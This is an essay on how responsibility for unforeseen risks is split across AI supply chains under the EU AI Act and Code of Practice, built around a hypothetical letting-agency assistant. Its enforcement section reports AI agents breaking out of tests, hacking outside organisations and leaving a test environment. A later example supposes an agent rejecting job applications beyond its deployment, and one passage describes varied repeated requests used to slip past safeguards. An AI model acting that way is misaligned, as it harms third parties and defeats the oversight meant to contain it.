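# Who owns a risk nobody anticipated when general-purpose AI models are deployed

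## The companies behind a deployed model, and what it means to own a risk

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks and be built into many different products. The company that develops it and places it on the market, called the model provider, seldom brings it to the public alone. Other firms run the model on their own computers, train it further or sell products built on it, and each controls part of what it does. When a model shows an ability or behaviour after release that nobody had planned for, it is often unclear who has to deal with the risk, who is legally responsible for it and who pays for the harm.

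In a hypothetical case, a model provider trains a model and delivers a copy to a cloud host. The host sells access through an API, which lets customers' software use the model on the host's computers. A small specialist firm fine-tunes the model, training it further on a smaller set of data, in this case several thousand letters between landlords and tenants. A product company (a "system provider") builds an assistant on the fine-tuned model, gives it access to each agency's old correspondence, and sells it under its own name to letting agencies. An agency that uses the assistant in its daily work is a "deployer".

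Six months after release, an employee at one agency pastes an anonymous complaint about mould into the assistant and asks who wrote it. The assistant compares the style with the letters on file and correctly names a tenant. The agency refuses to renew her lease.

Nobody involved set out to build a tool for identifying anonymous complainants. The model's ability to recognize prose style came from its original training, the letters improved it, and the link to old correspondence gave the model writing to compare against.

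### What each party can see and change

| Party | What it can see | What it can change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model provider | Its training data and its own tests; often not the prompts that go through the cloud host | The model itself, in a new version; the terms of use |
| Cloud host | Traffic, and stored prompts where the settings allow | Filters and access, including cutting a customer off |
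| Fine-tuner | The letters it trained on and its own test results | Its own version of the model, which it can retrain or withdraw |
| Product company | The instructions and tools it added, and whatever logs it keeps | Instructions, tools, the link to old letters, the choice of model |
| User at the agency | The question, the answer and what came of it | What to ask, and whether to act on the answer |

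The agency was the only party that saw the whole episode, and it had no reason to report it.

Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, describe a customer-service chatbot with much the same structure and also conclude that each party can generally see and control only what it manages directly. Even when several companies in a chain add plain-language instructions to the same model, each can see only its own, according to *Position is Power* (2025). A firm can also fine-tune a model without knowing how the developer built it, as Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, and the developer need not know how or why anyone will fine-tune it.

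A company at the end of the chain may therefore have to manage a risk it has never heard of. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a study with funding from Microsoft, give three reasons. A supplier may know about the risk and keep it to itself, most likely for commercial confidentiality. A supplier may not realise that it has created one. Or the risk may come from the way several companies' technologies interact, and appear only once somebody puts the system to use, which is what happened to the tenant. (Reed and colleagues call the firms that adapt a model "deployers", where EU law uses the word for the organisation that puts the finished system to work.)

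What a model provider sees also depends on how the customer buys the model. Amazon's cloud company, AWS, offers other companies' models through a service called Bedrock. AWS installs a copy of each model in accounts that the provider cannot enter, so the provider cannot see customers' prompts or the answers, according to AWS's *Data protection* page. In June 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began requiring prompts and answers for its most capable models to be stored for 30 days, including for most business customers who had previously had nothing stored. The reason, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, is that some attacks become visible only across many requests. Anthropic holds these records when a customer buys directly, but AWS holds them and may review them when the customer uses Bedrock. AWS's *Data retention* page states that the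 model provider does not receive them. A pattern of misuse that Anthropic could detect among its direct customers might therefore be visible only to AWS if it occurred on Bedrock.

Real supply chains are also more complicated than a row of five parties. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) started from 36 model providers and used over 13,000 public documents to map a network of about 9,700 organisations. Many hold several roles. OpenAI, for example, does research, provides models and runs its own chatbot. The map is densest around the large providers, because the search began with them, and it omits private deals, so it would probably not include my invented fine-tuner.

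Small firms like that one are often the least able to act. In *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023), Ian Brown warned that some companies that sell directly to customers will lack the power, access or capability to deal with every risk, and that they need a way to report problems up the chain to whoever can fix them.

### Three meanings of owning a risk

A company can own a risk in three senses. It can have the job of managing the risk, which means watching for it, reducing it and deciding when to withdraw the product. Strictly speaking, the "risk owner" is whoever has this job. A company can also be legally responsible for the risk, so that a court or regulator can hold it accountable, or it can bear the loss.

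Responsibility for managing a risk, legal liability for it and the resulting loss can fall on three different parties. Suppose the contracts give the product company the job of monitoring the assistant and handling complaints. A court then finds the letting agency liable because the agency refused the lease. By then the agency is bankrupt, so the tenant bears the loss, though she never used the assistant or signed any of the contracts behind it.

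After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, the US government held BP responsible for managing the clean-up and compensating the victims. Four years later, the political theorist Dennis Thompson noted in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014) that investigations and lawsuits had still not entirely settled which companies and individuals were responsible for the spill itself. Clean-up and compensation could start while the argument about fault went on.

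Among AI companies, the job of managing a risk can move while the other two stay put. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a system that lets business customers keep activity records in their own cloud accounts. Automated monitoring looks for signs of serious misuse. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says the alerts go to the customer's staff and nobody at Anthropic needs to review them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that customers' security teams now have to staff the alert queue. That does not by itself decide who is liable if the staff miss something.

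A company can also lose control over how its service is used while remaining answerable for it. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) describes a firm that sells a specialised AI service that another company's software calls on. The other company decides when and how to use the service and holds part of the record of what happened, but the specialist firm may still be answerable under its contracts or professional rules.

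### Unforeseen, unforeseeable and unassigned

"Nobody saw it coming" covers several different situations, and the letting agency's assistant can illustrate all of them with small changes.

In the account so far, nobody anticipated the risk. No one in the chain had asked what the assistant could infer from a file of old letters, although they could probably have found out with an afternoon of testing.

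An unforeseeable risk is one that nobody could have anticipated. Suppose the ability came from a quirk of the model's inner workings that no known test could detect until a year after release. However careful the companies were, they could have avoided the risk only by not releasing the model.

In a third version, a tester at the fine-tuning firm notices that the model is unusually good at matching letters to their writers and reports this internally. The firm does not pass the report on, because it does not know what tools the product company will add and no contract requires it to share such findings. The tester anticipated the risk, but it was unassigned, meaning that nobody had the job of dealing with it. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, found the same problem in large organisations, where people who knew about a defect may have lacked the power to fix it and people with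 the power may not have known about it, though he added that they usually should have known.

Whether a risk was foreseeable depends partly on how broadly one describes it. Nobody could have predicted that this assistant would name this tenant, but it is much easier to predict that software with many signed letters might identify the author of an unsigned one. Thompson favours the broader description when an executive pleads ignorance, and considers it enough that the executive should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. Reed and colleagues cite a more forgiving view from the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who proposed that many, perhaps most, AI errors are unforeseeable unless the system is explainable or transparent. I find Thompson's standard more convincing for a company that chose which tools and data to connect, but if the description is as broad as "someone may misuse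 the model", everything becomes foreseeable and an engineer learns nothing about what to test.

### How a model's abilities change after release

Testing a model before release is hard because what it can do may change afterward. People can let it use more computation on each answer, connect it to tools and other software, or fine-tune it, and the provider can update it. Users can also discover abilities it already had.

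Much of this takes little computation. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cites a review of 16 methods for improving a model after its main training. The methods generally needed less than 1% of the computation used in that training, and improved the model's abilities about as much as training with five times more computation would have.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute measured the effect of extra computation per answer on six models that Anthropic and OpenAI had released between May 2025 and March 2026. They allowed the models far more tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes, and let them submit answers repeatedly.

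| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Scores on two software-engineering tests rose by 1.3 points or less, though the usual budgets for those tests were already large. For mathematics and expert questions, the spread between models was nearly as large as the average gains, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as solved if any of its submissions was correct. When they counted only the first or the last submission in runs without feedback, success rates fell on most tests, but the pattern of gains stayed the same.

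All ten models tested on a separate set of 71 hacking exercises were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. This is the study's most relevant result for harmful abilities, and it means a provider testing at an ordinary budget can miss an ability that a customer later gets by paying for more computation.

The software around a model, which engineers call a harness or scaffold, controls what the model reads, which tools it can use and what happens to its answers. In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026), new tools and surrounding software raised an unchanged model's score from 28.0% to 33.3% on one coding test and from 52.2% to 54.2% on another. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), Qian, Zhao and colleagues had stronger models write software around a smaller one, GPT-5.4-mini. The best version raised its average score from 0.49 to 0.91 on four tests of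 reasoning about other people's beliefs and goals. Part of this gain came from a shortcut, since fixed rules were enough to answer one of the tests. Much of the rest came from moving work out of the model and into ordinary code, so a test of the model alone would have missed it.

Stronger models seem to need less of this help. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) reports a poor and often negative return from adding hand-designed structure to a capable model that already works as a coding agent. When software added to a strong model causes surprises, I expect them to come more from what it connects the model to, such as a file of tenants' letters, than from how it organises the model's reasoning.

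Fine-tuning can add a skill, but it can also change a model's behaviour well outside the subject of the new data. If the provider replaces the model behind an API, the product company's earlier tests were run on a model that its customers no longer use. A company that downloaded its own copy avoids this problem but keeps the old faults until it installs a newer version.

Sometimes nothing about the model has changed. Anthropic describes a technique in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will get past the safeguards. If one does, the model was already able to fulfill the request when it was released.

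### The problem of many hands

With this many contributors, each can blame the others. Dennis Thompson (1980), writing about government, named this the problem of many hands: so many officials contribute to a decision in so many ways that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it. He argued that responsibility should depend on what each person caused and whether they acted freely and knowingly, and he rejected the two usual answers of blaming whoever is at the top or blaming everyone together.

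That means examining excuses one at a time. A common one is "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have". The product company could say this of its assistant, since a competitor might have sold the agency something similar. But if the excuse is valid for one company, it is valid for the competitor too, and then, as Thompson observes, nobody is responsible. He also recommends describing the outcome more exactly. It is hard to say who caused a tenant to lose her home, but much easier to say who connected the assistant to old letters without checking what it could infer from them.

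AI adds two complications. First, Thompson's officials worked within one state, often under common superiors, whereas the companies in a supply chain are linked only by contracts and have commercial reasons to keep secrets. Second, training combines many people's judgements in a single model, according to *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026), which credits the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum with bringing the problem of many hands to computing. A flaw in any one of those judgements can then spread at once to every product built on the model, unless something further down the chain catches it.

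Four questions help to sort out a case of this kind, and their answers need not name the same party:

1. Who could have known about the risk? For the tenant, the product company could have, with a simple test, and so perhaps could the fine-tuner.
2. Who could have changed the system or stopped it? The product company could have cut the link to the old letters. The cloud host could only have shut off the whole service.
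3. Who had the duty to act? The product company had the job of monitoring under its contracts, and the court found that the agency had broken a legal duty of its own.
4. Who paid? The tenant did.

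## The EU AI Act: who becomes responsible when a system changes

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets separate duties for the companies that make models, the companies that build systems on them and the organisations that use those systems. Under the Act, a model is the trained core, such as the one behind a chatbot, and a system is the product a customer uses, including its interface, instructions and tools. A company that offers both has both sets of duties.

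The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. Some are medical devices or other products that already need an outside safety check. Others perform tasks listed in the Act, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams and rating people's credit. The classification depends on the system's intended purpose, not the model inside it, so the same model can be part of a high-risk system at one company and an ordinary system at another. Private tenancies are not on the list, so the high-risk rules probably would not apply to the letting agency's assistant.

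| Party | Main duties | In force in December 2026? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model provider | Document the model, inform companies that build on it, have a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data | Yes |
| Provider of a model with systemic risk | All of the above; also test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | Yes |
| System provider | Tell people when they are dealing with an AI; mark generated content | Yes |
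| System provider, high-risk system | Manage risks, test and document the system, monitor it after sale, report serious incidents | No |
| Deployer | Disclose deepfakes and the use of emotion recognition | Yes |
| Deployer, high-risk system | Follow the instructions, assign people to oversee the system, warn the provider of risks | No |

The Act's duties for model providers have applied since August 2025, according to the European Commission, the EU's executive, but providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Act also bans nine practices. Eight of the bans took effect in February 2025. The ninth, on systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, takes effect in December 2026, according to the Commission's *AI Act* page.

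The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments meant to simplify the Act, postponed them. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the member states' final approval at the end of June. Stand-alone systems such as recruiting tools now have until 2 December 2027, and systems built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028 (高, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 2026, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). The rules on who becomes a provider when a system changes belong to the high-risk chapter, so companies do not yet have to follow them.

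### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model providers, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order a company to reduce a risk and take a model off the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

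The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission wanted to know how companies protect their models from theft, what access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies also had to explain how they comply with copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The AI Office also opened a channel through which companies that build on a model can report its provider.

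The Commission's tone became harsher in the autumn, after AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) broke out of tests at several companies. On 11 September a Commission spokesman raised the possibility of restricting or recalling models in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) noted that the Commission had never before publicly mentioned a recall in connection with particular incidents. In October *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to a summary of that report in *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), the two companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient.

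In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) still described this as questioning, and the formal steps reported by then were requests for information, not fines or recalls. The AI Office may have plenty of time to impose fines. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, under draft procedural rules, any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year limit on fining a company, up to ten years in total.

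Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers a model that escapes before its release. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Soares (2026) quotes the Commission as saying that the systemic-risk duties apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told her that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment when a company puts something on the market, and that experts have no clear consensus on models still in testing. Soares also writes that OpenAI did not file a report required by the Act after its models left their test environment in May and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of code.

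### Three ways to become the provider of someone else's system

Article 25 deals with companies that take over a system another company made. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* gives the text with the Omnibus amendments. A distributor, importer, deployer or anyone else becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties, by doing any of these:

- putting its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market, though a contract can allocate the duties differently;
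- making a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk afterward;
- changing the intended purpose of an ordinary system, such as a general chatbot, so that it becomes high-risk.

The company that first sold the system then stops being the provider of that particular system, but it still has to help the new provider. Before the Omnibus, Article 25(2) required it to cooperate closely and to supply necessary information and reasonable technical access, but gave little detail. The amended version is more specific. Where relevant, the first provider must hand over enough technical documentation to check the system against the provider's duties. It must also tell the new provider about "known limitations and failure modes" and give targeted access for testing.

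This partly solves the problem in the previous section, where a tester noticed that a model was good at matching letters to their writers and the tester's firm told nobody outside. If the firm had sold a complete system and a customer had put it to a high-risk use, the firm would have had to pass the finding on. But the first provider has to warn only about limitations it knows about. If it never noticed a fault, the new provider has to find it with whatever access it gets.

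A first provider can also avoid the Article 25(2) duty to help a new provider entirely, by clearly specifying that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. This exception seems to cover only a change of purpose, since a system that is already high-risk cannot become so. A customer who ignores the restriction still becomes the provider, but must meet the provider's obligations without that help.

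The seller of a general chatbot may qualify for the exemption just by adding a one-sentence restriction to its terms of use, but this is unsettled. Daniel Schnurr, a professor of information systems, asks in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) what form the restriction must take and whether the seller needs technical safeguards to back it up. He wrote the paper for a Brussels think tank, in a series with support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. He also points out that there is no such exemption from the separate duty of suppliers, under Article 25(4), to agree in writing on what information they will provide.

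According to Schnurr, the Act does not appear to require a company that modifies a system to tell the original provider. A provider with thousands of API customers may therefore never learn that one of them has become responsible for the system in its place.

### Changes that nobody planned

"Substantial modification" is the part of Article 25 most relevant to unforeseen risks. Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must carry out a conformity assessment, sometimes with an outside body, to check that the system meets the high-risk requirements. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a later change "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. The modified system counts as new and needs a new assessment.

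A company can therefore become responsible for a system because the vendor did not anticipate how it would be changed. In one of Schnurr's examples, a retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its HR department starts using the system to evaluate existing employees for promotion and feeds it their performance reviews and attendance records. It also adds a feature that judges applicants from video recordings. If the vendor's assessment did not anticipate these changes, the retailer has probably made a substantial modification and become the provider, which makes it responsible for managing whatever risks the video feature turns out to create.

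Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might apply the system to all its vacancies, retrain it on the last twelve months of applications, or lower the cut-off for the shortlist on the vendor's own settings page. The vendor might replace the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one. Any of these could alter who gets an interview, and whether the change counts as substantial depends heavily on what the vendor wrote in the first assessment. Schnurr observes that this gives vendors a strategic choice about how wide a range of changes to plan for. A vendor remains the provider when a change it planned for happens, so the fewer changes it plans for, the more of its customers risk becoming providers themselves.

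### Risks that come to light without any change

These rules apply only when somebody changes the system. Often, though, a user discovers an ability that the system had from the start. Since no one has modified the system, the provider remains the provider, and the important question is how thoroughly it had to look for such abilities beforehand.

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify the "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" of using it as intended, and to evaluate the risks of foreseeable misuse. The wording for models is a little wider, because Article 3(65) defines systemic risk partly by a model's "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects". A harm that has already happened can therefore count even if nobody could have predicted it. Neither article specifies how broadly to describe a risk before asking whether it was foreseeable, and the breadth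 of the description made a large difference in the tenant's case.

Monitoring can later reveal risks that the first assessment of a high-risk system did not cover. For as long as people use the system, Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how it performs, including, where relevant, how it interacts with other AI systems. Article 9 then requires the provider to evaluate any further risks these data reveal. Deployers must also monitor the system and tell the provider if they think it has become dangerous.

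Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, to the national authority. In the Act as adopted in 2024, the usual deadline is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, with ten days for a death and two for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The authorities may not all be ready. 高 reported that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would serve as their contact point.

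Under the Act, the provider of a high-risk system owns its unforeseen risks. But the provider has to act on such a risk only once evidence of it arrives, and deployers, who may not recognise that evidence, hold much of it. The letting agency, for example, saw its assistant name the tenant and thought the product was working well.

### When fine-tuning makes someone a model provider

A separate test applies to the models themselves. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on when a company that fine-tunes or otherwise alters another company's model (a "downstream modifier") becomes a model provider itself. It does if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

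Since that is hard to judge, the guidelines use computation as an indicator. A modifier becomes a provider if the modification takes more than one third of the computation used to train the original model. Even then, its duties cover only the modification, so it has to document what it changed and what new data it used. The European Commission expects modifiers to reach the threshold only in exceptional circumstances.

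The invented fine-tuner in the previous section would fall far below the threshold. Suppose its letters amount to 2.5 million tokens, it trains on them three times, and the model has 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token, which gives 4.5 × 10¹⁸ operations. If the original model took 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, or roughly 700,000 times what the firm used.

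Many developers do not publish how much computation they used, so the guidelines include a fallback threshold for a modifier that cannot know or estimate the figure. If the original model has systemic risk, the threshold is one third of the 10²⁵ operations above which the Act presumes such risk. For other models, it is one third of the 10²³ operations the Commission uses to identify a general-purpose model.

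The fallback can be far stricter than the ordinary rule. If a model without systemic risk took 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train, a modifier that knows this figure can use 3 × 10²⁴ operations before it becomes a provider. A modifier that doesn't know it can use only 3.3 × 10²², about 90 times less. A developer that keeps its training compute secret can therefore make its customers responsible sooner, although most fine-tuning uses less compute than even the lower threshold.

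The Commission still gave the one-third threshold in April 2026, and Schnurr relied on the same guidelines in June. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The threshold is easy to apply, which matters to small firms, but it is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. A company could combine several of the improvement methods described in the previous section that need little computation, make a model much more capable and stay well under the one-third threshold. The Commission could in principle still find a significant change, because computation is only an indicator. But a modifier that stays below the threshold will probably assume that it has no duties as a model provider, while the original provider has tested only the version it released.

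### A recruiting tool, four hospital systems and an agent

In the easiest of Schnurr's examples to resolve, a company uses an API to build a recruiting tool on another company's general chat system, which is not sold for high-risk uses. The tool sends the system a job description and a batch of CVs with a carefully written prompt, and gets back a ranked shortlist with reasons. Although nobody has altered the model, the company building the tool has changed the system's purpose to recruitment, which is on the high-risk list, so it becomes the provider of a high-risk system. If the tool turns out to mark down applicants with gaps in their careers, the company that built it has to find and fix the problem.

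The company might instead give the chat system to all its staff as a general assistant. People in HR would still rank candidates themselves, but they would ask the assistant to summarise CVs, and some would ask it for systematic comparisons of skills and degrees. Schnurr finds it unclear whether the company has then changed the system's purpose, and he has the same doubt about a university whose lecturers use a chat system to write sample solutions and then mark exams against them by hand.

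His hospital example involves four systems from four vendors:

- System A estimates a patient's risk before surgery.
- System B suggests doses of anaesthetic, and is more cautious with patients whom A rates as high-risk.
- System C watches patients on the ward and raises an alarm if they get worse. It has a tighter alarm threshold for patients whom A rates as high-risk, and a looser one for low-risk patients, so that nurses get fewer false alarms.
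- System D helps to allocate beds and plan discharges, partly on the basis of C's output.

A's vendor then recalibrates its system on newer data from more patients, and its estimates for elderly people improve. The vendor had described this kind of update in advance, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But B and C may now receive scores unlike those their vendors used to validate them. Suppose an 80-year-old woman who would have counted as high-risk last month now counts as low-risk, and the new score is more accurate. C responds by loosening her alarm threshold. C's vendor had found that threshold safe for patients who scored low under the old calibration, but they were a different group. Although nobody has changed C, it could miss a deterioration that it would have caught before the update.

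A's vendor knew about the update, and the hospital knew how it had connected the systems, but C's vendor may have known neither. Any of them could have helped. The hospital could have disconnected A from C until somebody had tested the new scores, A's vendor could have delayed the update, and C's vendor could have recalibrated the alarm. Their duties are less clear. Each vendor has to monitor its own system, including its interactions with other AI systems where relevant (Article 72), and the hospital has to follow the instructions and report problems it notices. The Act names an owner for each of the four systems but none for the connections between them, where this risk arose. A fine under the Act would not compensate the patient, who would have to bring a claim under liability law.

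Agents raise a different problem. In Schnurr's last variant, the provider of a general chat system adds planning and the ability to use other software, and a company connects the resulting agent to its internal systems. The agent then does something that nobody deployed it to do and that would be high-risk in a purpose-built product. For example, a manager might ask it to clear a backlog of email, and it might sort through job applications in the inbox and reject some.

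Article 25(1)(c) applies to someone who modifies a system's intended purpose, and here nobody did. The provider may have ruled out high-risk uses in its terms, and the company only wanted its email answered. Schnurr concludes that the provision is not well suited to a system whose purpose emerges from its own behaviour, and he asks the AI Office for guidance on dividing responsibility between the agent's provider and the company using it. The company seems the better first choice to take responsibility for the agent's day-to-day use, because it decides which inboxes and databases the agent can reach. But only the provider can change how the agent behaves for every customer at once.

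### The case for leaving routine updates alone

There are good reasons not to treat every change as substantial, or every unusual use as a new purpose, even though doing so could close several of these gaps. Companies update AI systems constantly, and a vendor that faces a new conformity assessment each time will update less often. The hospital's patients would then have kept receiving the less accurate risk scores. Schnurr argues that treating routine changes as substantial would normally be disproportionate, particularly since providers have to monitor their systems anyway. Under the Act, changes to a system that keeps learning after sale already do not count as substantial if the provider set them out in its first assessment.

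A lower bar would also turn many organisations into providers when they are poorly equipped to do a provider's job. If summarising a CV were enough, any employer with a chatbot licence might have to run a conformity assessment on a system it did not build and cannot inspect. The one-third threshold likewise keeps most firms that fine-tune a model from becoming model providers. The basic idea behind Article 25 is also sensible, because the company that decides to use a chatbot for hiring knows more about that use than the chatbot's maker does, and it chose to take the risk.

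The cost argument has limits, though. A reassessment need not start from scratch, because the Commission's general guide to product rules, on which the Act's idea of substantial modification draws, does not require a company to repeat tests on parts of a product that a modification leaves unaffected. Small updates can also add up, leaving a system very different from the one its provider assessed even though no single update was substantial. Schnurr suggests checking periodically whether a series of updates together amounts to a substantial modification, but concedes that this would add to the burden.

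There is also a much stronger case for sparing companies a full reassessment than for letting them stay silent about a change. A's vendor could have sent the hospital a short notice that A's scores were about to shift, and the hospital could have forwarded it to the makers of B and C. That would have taken very little effort and might have prevented the missed alarm. According to Schnurr, the Act largely does not specify how companies should notify one another of such changes, and he wants the guidelines that the AI Office was preparing in June 2026 to do so.

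## The EU Code of Practice: naming a risk owner inside the developer

The AI Act makes a company responsible for the systemic risks of its models but doesn't specify who inside the company should manage those risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025, fills that gap. It is voluntary and has three chapters. Two, on transparency and copyright, are for every model provider. The third, on safety and security, matters only to the few companies whose models carry systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

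The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. Many of the 21 are small firms that probably have no model with systemic risk. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who drafted the safety chapter explain that they assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. They worried that the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations would soon cover hundreds of models, and they asked the Commission to limit the duties to the most advanced ones.

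A company that does not sign the Code has the same duties under the Act. It must show the AI Office by other means that it complies, for instance by comparing its own measures with those in the Code. It can also expect more requests for information. Signatories may withdraw at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

### Four responsibilities

In Commitment 8 of the safety chapter, signatories promise to define who manages systemic risk at every level of the company. Measure 8.1 divides the work into four responsibilities. The table follows the text of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues.

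| Responsibility | What it involves | Who would normally hold it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or another independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks, the processes for assessing and reducing them, and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run the activities that may create the risk, such as the head of research or head of product |
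| Support and monitoring | Helping the owners and checking their work, including by conducting risk assessments | At least one executive who does not run those activities, such as a chief risk officer |
| Assurance | Telling the board whether the arrangements are adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside auditors where appropriate |

A company that adopts the arrangement in the last column can presume it has met the measure. It may instead choose a different arrangement that suits its structure, and small companies get a simpler version.

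The heads of research and product can change the model, which is a reason to make one of them the risk owner even though this may look like a conflict of interest. The head of research decides what goes into a training run, and the head of product decides when a feature launches. If a safety department owned the risk, it would have to persuade them to make every change, and they could treat the risk as somebody else's problem.

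The managers who own the risks have the most to lose from a delay, which gives them a reason to judge a new risk acceptable. The Code therefore calls for a separate executive to monitor them. Risk managers call these two roles the first and second lines of defence. But Measure 8.1 does not give the second line a veto over a release, so if the chief risk officer thinks a new ability is dangerous and the head of product disagrees, someone above them both has to decide.

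The other two measures in Commitment 8 cover resources and culture. Signatories must give people with these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. They should also encourage employees to raise concerns, and one sign of success is that they act on those reports. A signatory that failed to escalate a tester's warning, as the fine-tuning firm did, would fall short of Measure 8.3.

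The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, examines Commitment 8 and concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it identifies as most in need of clarification. The study interprets the measure according to its ordinary wording, its purpose, and the surrounding text and related law. It also applies two general principles of EU law, proportionality and *effet utile*, which means reading a rule so that it has a practical effect. It then compares the measures with good practice in other safety-critical industries. It recommends what providers should do first under each measure and includes a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

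Interpreting the Code by its purpose matters most for risks that nobody anticipated. A company could satisfy the wording with an organisation chart that names a person for every role. If the purpose is to ensure that somebody manages each systemic risk, the chart must also cover risks that the company discovers later.

### A new ability, step by step

Suppose the model behind the letting agency's assistant is advanced enough for the safety chapter to apply. Some months after release, it turns out the model can identify the author of almost any anonymous text if it has a few other samples of that person's writing. One refused lease is too small to count as a systemic risk, but the same ability could expose whistleblowers and anonymous critics across the EU.

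The provider might learn of an unanticipated risk through the monitoring that Measure 3.5 requires after release. Samwald and colleagues list possible methods, including user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for people who find faults, and watching public forums. The provider must also give some independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with as few safeguards as possible, unless the model is no riskier than one already judged safe. It can normally delay publication of their findings by at most 30 business days.

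These rules are circular, however, because monitoring under Measure 3.5 is part of the analysis of each systemic risk the provider has already identified. A provider watching for its model helping with bioweapons and cyberattacks may not notice that users are unmasking anonymous writers. But the monitoring must also gather information about the model's abilities and effects in general, and the provider must use what it learns when it next looks for new risks. A company that took the purpose of the Code seriously would therefore monitor for more than the risks on its current list.

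Measure 2.1 governs how a risk gets onto that list. Four risks are always on it:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

The provider must also look for other systemic risks among risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include threats to privacy, so the ability to identify anonymous writers is at least a candidate. To count as systemic, a risk must be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale.

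The provider makes that judgement itself. It could argue that older software can also compare writing styles, so the risk is not specific to advanced models. An opponent could reply that older software needed an expert and long samples, whereas this model works for anyone. If the provider decides the risk is not systemic, the safety chapter requires nothing more of it on that risk. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, objects that the AI Office depends heavily on providers' own definitions, and that companies do not have to disclose that matters such as when to stop testing are choices they made. Under the Code, the AI Office can at least ask a signatory for a record of its key decisions.

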